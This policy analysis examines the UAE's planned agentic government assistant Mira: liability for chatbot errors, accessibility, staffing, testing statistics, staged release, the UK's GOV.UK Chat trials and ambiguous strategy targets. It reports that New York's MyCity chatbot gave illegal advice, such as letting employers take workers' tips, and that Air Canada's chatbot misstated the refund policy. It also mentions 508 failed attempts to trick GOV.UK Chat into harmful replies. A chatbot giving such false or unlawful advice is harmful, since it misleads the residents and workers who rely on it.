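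*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in the Canadian province of British Columbia, is often cited as evidence that organisations are responsible for what their chatbots say. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot said passengers could apply for a cheaper bereavement fare after buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's website said they could not, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline suggested it was not liable for the chatbot's statements, but a tribunal disagreed and ordered it to pay about C$812 (roughly US$600), including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply.

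Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chat. Mira's users should also be able to save what it tells them, because otherwise the organisation they were complaining about would have the only copy.

The ruling is weaker support for someone suing over Mira because it came from a small-claims tribunal, does not bind other Canadian courts and has no authority in the UAE. It was also about a company's refund. If Mira wrongly told a resident she could stay another three months, a UAE court might cancel her fines but still decide that it could not give her a permit she did not qualify for.

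A supplier would usually be responsible to the entity that hired it, under their contract. The user has no contract with the supplier, so suing it would be difficult. An entity that accepts a low limit on the supplier's liability should expect to pay for large mistakes itself.

The legal effect of the user's approval is also unclear. An entity might argue that the shop's owner accepted responsibility by approving the application. That argument is reasonable for a misspelled name that the approval screen showed clearly, but not for information that Mira never showed, such as the false end date for the manager's job. The decree-law on AI in federal entities, announced in December, or the Cabinet regulations that will follow it could settle several of these questions.

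### Correcting wrong advice

Mira can also cause harm by giving wrong advice, even without carrying out a transaction. New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website in October 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was giving illegal advice. For example, it told employers they could take part of their workers' tips and told landlords they could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers.

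New York City kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings that answers could be wrong. The warnings may have discouraged some people from relying on it, but they didn't help any business owner who had already followed its advice. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said the city would shut it down.

The MyCity chatbot only answered questions, used older technology and had no access to a user's official records. Mira should be able to give more specific answers, such as when a user's permit expires. But this could make users more likely to trust its mistakes, and Mira might also act on those mistakes.

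When staff find a wrong answer, they should identify everyone who received it and send them a correction. Temporary chat records would make this possible. If the advice caused a late fee, the entity should refund it without waiting for a complaint.

### Who might find Mira difficult to use

Saseendran reports that Mira is meant to make services more accessible, and it probably will for many people. Speaking is easier than filling in a form for someone who struggles to read, has poor eyesight or finds typing painful. Plain language will also help people who read well but do not know the government's terms. A cleaner could ask, "Can I change jobs?" without knowing which permit she needs.

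Speech does not help everyone. A deaf user needs text or sign language, and the software may not understand someone who has a speech impairment or speaks a less common language. If a user cannot read the approval screen, Mira has to read it aloud and let her repeat or change each part.

Almost everyone in the UAE uses the internet, but some people share a phone, have an old one that cannot run the necessary apps, or buy mobile data in small amounts. A domestic worker who borrows her employer's phone would have little privacy when using Mira. People in these situations might be a small share of the population but a much larger share of those with serious problems.

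Mira is likely to widen access for people who have a suitable phone but find forms difficult, and to reduce access for others if it becomes the only channel. The government can avoid that reduction by keeping service centres and phone lines open, in line with its older service standards. Denmark made digital post from public authorities compulsory in 2014, but still lets people opt out if they cannot use it.

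Mira could also help at a service centre. An employee could sit with an older customer, let him explain the problem aloud and check the form with him. This would cost more than leaving him to use the app at home, but he would get the faster service without having to learn the technology.

### How employees' work will change

Officials and academics expect Mira to take over routine work and leave employees with the difficult cases. Al Sayed Bakhit, a professor at Zayed University, told Al Bayan that Mira would reduce pressure on service centres and give staff more time for complicated transactions. Saleh Al Hammouri, an adviser at the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government, said it would not replace employees, but that they would need training to manage AI systems instead of processing transactions themselves. ICP's *Enabling Agentic AI* also expects AI agents to let its employees concentrate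 on "higher-value work".

Managers could easily overestimate how many staff Mira will free. Suppose a service centre handles 200 requests a day: 180 simple ones that take five minutes each and 20 harder ones that take 30 minutes each. If Mira handles 90 per cent of the simple requests, the number left for staff falls by 81 per cent, from 200 to 38. But the staff time needed falls by only 54 per cent, from 25 hours to 11.5. A manager who cut staff in proportion to the fall in requests would leave too few people for the hard cases, and the queues would return.

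The work could also become more tiring. Employees would spend most of the day with people who are upset, have urgent deadlines or have already argued with the assistant. They would need the power to correct a mistake, not just report it to another department. Few of them would still process ordinary applications, so new employees might never learn what a normal case looks like and would find it harder to spot Mira's errors. Regular practice on routine cases would help.

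It is unclear whether the government will eventually employ fewer people. Virgin Radio Dubai's *UAE steps up agentic AI drive for next phase of government transformation* reports that Gergawi described AI as a way to enhance human abilities. But the UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026) lists lower operating costs among the programme's benefits, and staff are a large part of the cost of running a service centre. The government could cut jobs gradually by not replacing people who leave.

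Employees at private typing centres may be more exposed than federal employees, because the government's training programme is for federal employees and Mira is meant to do much of what the centres charge for. Some of the centres' staff know the forms, speak several languages and have their customers' trust, so the government could pay them to help people who find Mira difficult.

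## Testing Mira and measuring the 50 per cent target

The UAE government has opened two laboratories to test services before Mira launches. One approves the services that federal entities build with agentic AI, and the other lets the public try some of them at the GITEX technology fair in Dubai. Neither appears to have published results yet.

### The two laboratories

The approval laboratory opened in October 2026, according to Al Bayan. Entities use it to choose priority services, test them with customers and record their experience. The laboratory assesses each service, helps the entity fix problems, and checks that the service is ready before it launches or expands. It is also meant to hold all entities to the same level of quality. The government does not appear to have announced what that level is, how many tests a service needs, or what error rate would fail it.

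The laboratory is not independent. It belongs to the services track that bin Taliah leads, which also has to get services ready for March, and it helps entities develop the services it later approves. This should make problems quicker to fix, but it puts its staff in an awkward position if they have to tell a minister in February that a service is not ready. An auditor from outside the programme should make the final check on the riskiest services, such as residence permits.

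Mira Lab, the public laboratory, opened at GITEX in December with 27 federal entities, about half the number that attended the June workshop. According to Al Bayan, visitors can try services for passports, permits and medical appointments, as well as paying a traffic fine, attesting a school certificate, registering at a university or applying for a disability card. Other services are for accountants who need a licence, private boat owners, and importers of protected animals and plants. The industry ministry is showing a package of 13 services for industrial investors.

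The list from the fair goes well beyond the five areas that officials named for March. They have not said that everything on it will open then, so it is not a confirmed launch plan.

### What a demonstration can show

A demonstration is a good way to find confusing questions. If several visitors hesitate over the same question, the team can rewrite it that evening. Bin Taliah said the laboratory would let government teams measure how efficient and easy to use the services are, and a fair is a reasonable place to start measuring ease of use.

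Staff ask visitors about Mira's ease, clarity, speed and how well it meets their needs. These ratings are a poor way to find out whether Mira gets the right result. A visitor could give it high marks on all four even if it had prepared the wrong permit, because in real life she would discover the mistake only when the permit arrived.

What the demonstrations show also depends on whose records they use, which officials have not explained. An invented applicant with a valid passport, one employer and a current address will get through easily, but some real applicants have misspelled names or old addresses in their records, or are changing jobs. A demonstration also cannot show how Mira handles tens of thousands of requests an hour, or fraudsters who have had a month to study it.

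### How many tests are enough

Suppose 300 people renew a residence permit through Mira in a trial and none suffers a serious error. The testers need to define "serious" before the trial starts. Serious errors could include changing the wrong record, taking money wrongly, revealing someone's data or wrongly refusing an application.

A service with a true error rate of 1 per cent could still complete 300 tests without an error. It would have a 99 per cent chance of passing each test, so its chance of passing them all would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Statisticians therefore take a perfect score to mean, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true error rate is no higher than about 1 per cent.

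When a set of tests finds no errors, dividing three by the number of tests gives the highest plausible error rate. This shortcut for the calculation is called the rule of three.

| Tests with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors per million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 100 |

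The true error rate may be much lower than these limits, but the team cannot establish that from the tests alone. If the team finds one error in the trial, it needs about 475 tests, not 300, to keep the limit at 1 per cent.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Running the same 30 cases ten times each does not give 300 independent tests, because Mira may handle a case the same way every time. Splitting 300 tests equally across 20 services leaves only 15 for each, and a perfect score on those 15 would still allow an error rate of about 18 per cent for that service.

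### A staged release

Testing can reach large numbers safely if it starts where a mistake cannot hurt anyone and expands to more people as the evidence improves. The stages below would apply to each service separately. The numbers are suggestions, and a service that can do little harm could use smaller ones.

| Stage | What happens | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Mira processes 3,000 closed requests, using copies of the records | It makes any serious error |
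| Staff trial | 300 federal employees renew their own documents, and an official checks each request before Mira submits it | The official catches a serious error, or requests often get stuck |
| Small public trial | 3,000 volunteers use Mira, and an employee reviews every refusal | A serious error reaches a user, or staff cannot answer handovers within a working day |
| Wider release | Mira opens to 10 per cent of users, then half, then everyone | Errors exceed a published limit in any service or language |

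Testing on past cases takes little work because software can compare most of Mira's results with the original decisions. Where they differ, an official should look at the file, since the original decision may be wrong. Old files contain completed forms rather than chat messages, so the team would also need people to write the requests that might have led to those forms.

The staff trial tests the live connections between systems. Federal employees use the same services as the public, such as those for passports and schools, but they know the government's vocabulary, so they will get less confused. The public trial is needed to test how well Mira helps people who don't know which permit they want.

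A strict stopping rule will sometimes stop a good service. If Mira made a serious error in only one of every 10,000 requests, it would still have about a 26 per cent chance of making at least one such error in a test of 3,000 past cases. The team would then have to find the cause, fix it and repeat the test with new cases, since Mira might now pass the old ones only because the team had fixed those particular mistakes. A delay of a few weeks seems acceptable for a service where an error can take away someone's right to live in the country. For appointment bookings, the government could tolerate a few errors and fix them as they appear.

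Teams should write down the stopping rules before they see any results. Sheikh Mohammed has promised Mira for March, so a team that finds a fault in February will be tempted to dismiss it as minor. The UK Cabinet Office's *Test, Learn and Grow Playbook* (2026) similarly advises government teams to end a round of testing with a decision to continue, pause, scale or stop.

Mira Lab opened about 12 weeks before the start of March. That is probably enough time to test passport renewals on past cases and staff, because the authority issues a passport within two days of accepting a request. Residence permits take longer and vary more. The government could keep its March date by opening the riskier services that month as a public trial with a limited number of places.

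### The UK's trials

The UK has released its own government assistant, GOV.UK Chat, in roughly this way. It answers questions using guidance on the government's website. Government Transformation's *Government chatbot trial reveals accuracy issues* describes the earliest trial. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers the two later pilots, and its *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) covers the launch.

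| Stage | People | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 2023 | 1,000 invited | Not given |
| Web pilot, from 2024 | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 | 2,670 in four weeks |
| Unadvertised launch in the app, 26 March 2026 | More than 7,800 by mid-May | More than 15,000 |
| Official launch in the app, 14 May 2026 | All app users | Not given |

About 70 per cent of people in the first trial found the answers useful, but the trial also found problems with accuracy. The share of accurate answers later rose from 76 per cent in the earliest benchmark to 90 per cent. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for content published on GOV.UK, so an answer that dealt with only part of a question could fail.

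The chatbot also answered only 88 per cent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 per cent accuracy figure counts only the answers it gave, the chatbot answered about 79 per cent of those questions accurately (0.88 × 0.9).

The satisfaction figures are much weaker evidence. The Government Digital Service reports that 73 per cent of surveyed app users found the chatbot useful and 64 per cent were satisfied. But the app study analysed only 45 survey responses, so those percentages correspond to 33 and 29 people. With so few responses, the true share of users who found it useful could easily be between 60 and 86 per cent, even if the respondents were typical.

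Users also made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving a harmful or inappropriate response, and all of them failed. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. A skilled attacker might succeed more often, because the people in the pilots were mostly ordinary users.

Mira's team could copy several of the UK's methods. UK researchers read the chatbot's logs, gave 99 people five timed tasks each, and asked 15 others to keep a diary for a week. A diary can show that someone gave up on the chatbot and phoned a call centre, which the logs would not record. Developers also judged each new version on six criteria, including accuracy, completeness and reliability. A change had to improve at least one criterion without worsening any other, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

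The UK took almost three years to go from its first prototype, in July 2023, to officially launching an assistant that only answers questions. The UAE doesn't need to take that long, because the models available in 2023 were far weaker and some of the UK's progress came from replacing them. But the UK's figures would not be good enough for Mira, which might file the wrong application before the user can catch the mistake. Users of the UK assistant can check a doubtful answer against the linked guidance.

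GOV.UK Chat was still "experimental" in August 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users when the chatbot officially launched, and that they have to opt in to use the chatbot.

The UK is also experimenting with an assistant closer to Mira. HTN's *DSIT partners with Anthropic on AI assistant* (2026) describes an agentic system that will guide people through government processes. The first pilot of an AI agent helped people aged 16 to 24 explore careers and training, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app*. No error rates from the pilot appear to be public. In March 2027, the month Mira is due to open, the UK plans to add "agentic answers" to GOV.UK Chat. These will be faster and more complete than its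 current answers but will not carry out transactions.

### The strategy's targets

Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet Approves Mira, the AI-Powered Government Concierge Agent for Streamlined Services* (2026) lists the five numerical targets in the AI strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November. The government does not appear to have published a baseline measurement for any of them.

| Target | What is unclear |
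|---|---|
| Agentic AI supports 50 per cent of government operations, services and procedures | What counts as one service, and how much AI it needs |
| 80,000 federal employees trained | Whether they have to pass a test or only attend |
| At least 90 per cent of agentic AI models and systems used within secure government infrastructure | What counts as secure, and whether a small internal tool counts as much as Mira |
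| At least 50 per cent less time to carry out operations and develop strategies | Whether this means employees' working time or the customer's wait |
| Quality and accuracy of government outputs improved by 90 per cent | How accurate they are now, and what "by 90 per cent" means |

The time target could be met without customers noticing. If a permit needs ten minutes of an employee's work but spends three days in a queue, halving the working time saves the customer five minutes, while halving the whole process would save about a day and a half.

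The accuracy target is the hardest to interpret. If 80 per cent of a ministry's outputs are correct today, raising that figure by 90 per cent would give 152 per cent, which is impossible. The Cabinet may mean that errors should fall by 90 per cent, leaving 98 per cent of outputs correct, or that accuracy should reach 90 per cent, which would allow five times as many errors.

### Half of what?

The headline target of 50 per cent has a similar problem. A hypothetical government with 100 services might handle 80 per cent of all transactions through just ten of them. Another 50 services might together account for 10 per cent, and the remaining 40 for the last 10 per cent.

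| Services converted to agentic AI | Share of services | Share of transactions |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 rarely used ones | 50% | 10% |
| The ten popular ones | 10% | 80% |

The government could meet its target by converting the 50 rarely used services, which would leave nine in ten transactions unchanged. Converting the ten popular ones instead would change most people's experience but fall far short of the target. Counting every service equally strengthens entities' existing incentive to start with simple, rarely used ones.

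Starting with rarely used services can still make sense, because a fault affects fewer people while the team is learning. It becomes misleading only if officials then announce that AI handles half of government services and let people assume this means half of the work.

Packages make the count even more flexible, since the industry ministry's package at Mira Lab could count as one service or as 13. An entity that merges three services into one makes things easier for customers but has fewer conversions to report.

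Counting transactions is better, but it can also overstate Mira's role. In the invented example, suppose the ten popular services are available through Mira, a quarter of their users choose it, and 90 per cent of those users get the correct result. Mira would then correctly complete 18 per cent of all transactions (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9), even though those services account for 80 per cent. The government should publish the share of services converted, the share of transactions those services represent, and the share of all transactions that Mira completes correctly.

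### A short scorecard

Bakhit and Al Hammouri, the two UAE academics who expect Mira to free employees for difficult cases, also told Al Bayan how they would judge it. Bakhit proposed measuring the time it saves, the number of steps it cuts and the share of transactions completed on the first attempt. Al Hammouri wanted to look beyond the number of transactions to the hours saved, the procedures eliminated, and customers' trust and satisfaction.

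Their suggestions are sensible, and most fit into a scorecard that the government could publish for each service every three months. The main omission is errors, especially ones the user does not notice.

| Measure | How to count it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | Requests that end in the correct result the user asked for, as a share of all valid requests | Leaving out people who gave up |
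| First-attempt success | Requests completed correctly with no resubmission or handover | Treating a second attempt as a new request |
| Time saved | The customer's total time, compared with the old service | Leaving out failed requests |
| Wrongful refusals | Refusals that an employee finds to be wrong when checking a random sample | Counting only successful appeals |
| Handovers | The share of requests passed to an employee, and how long users then wait | Making it hard to reach a person |
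| Results by language | All of the above, for each language | Publishing only an average |

The completion rate depends heavily on which requests are counted and whether the results are checked. Suppose Mira receives 1,000 valid requests. It finishes 870, but gets 20 of those wrong. It hands another 80 to employees, who complete 70 correctly, and the other 50 users give up. The completion rate is 92 per cent, because Mira and the employees completed 920 requests correctly. Counting only the requests Mira finished itself would give 98 per cent, or 100 per cent if nobody checked the results.

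Measuring wrongful refusals requires a random check because many people never appeal. If Mira refuses 1,000 applications and 15 people win an appeal, the error rate appears to be 1.5 per cent. If employees then re-examine 300 randomly chosen refusals and find 18 mistakes, the real rate is probably closer to 6 per cent.

A low handover rate could mean that Mira handles difficult cases well, or that users cannot find the button to reach a human. The waiting time and the completion rate help distinguish the two.

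Trust and satisfaction are worth surveying, as Al Hammouri suggests, but the results should appear beside the scorecard and not replace any of it, because users do not always notice mistakes. Bakhit's count of steps is also useful, as long as nobody lowers it by putting three forms on one screen.

Both academics chose to measure time saved, which is the easiest measure to exaggerate. Suppose Mira saves ten minutes on 95 per cent of requests, but each of the other 5 per cent goes wrong and takes the user three extra hours. The average saving is 30 seconds. Officials could truthfully report that most people save ten minutes, so they should publish the average as well.

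To calculate any saving, entities need to know how long the old service took, including travel, queues and looking for documents. This will be much harder to measure once they have redesigned their services, so they should time a sample of ordinary customers before March.
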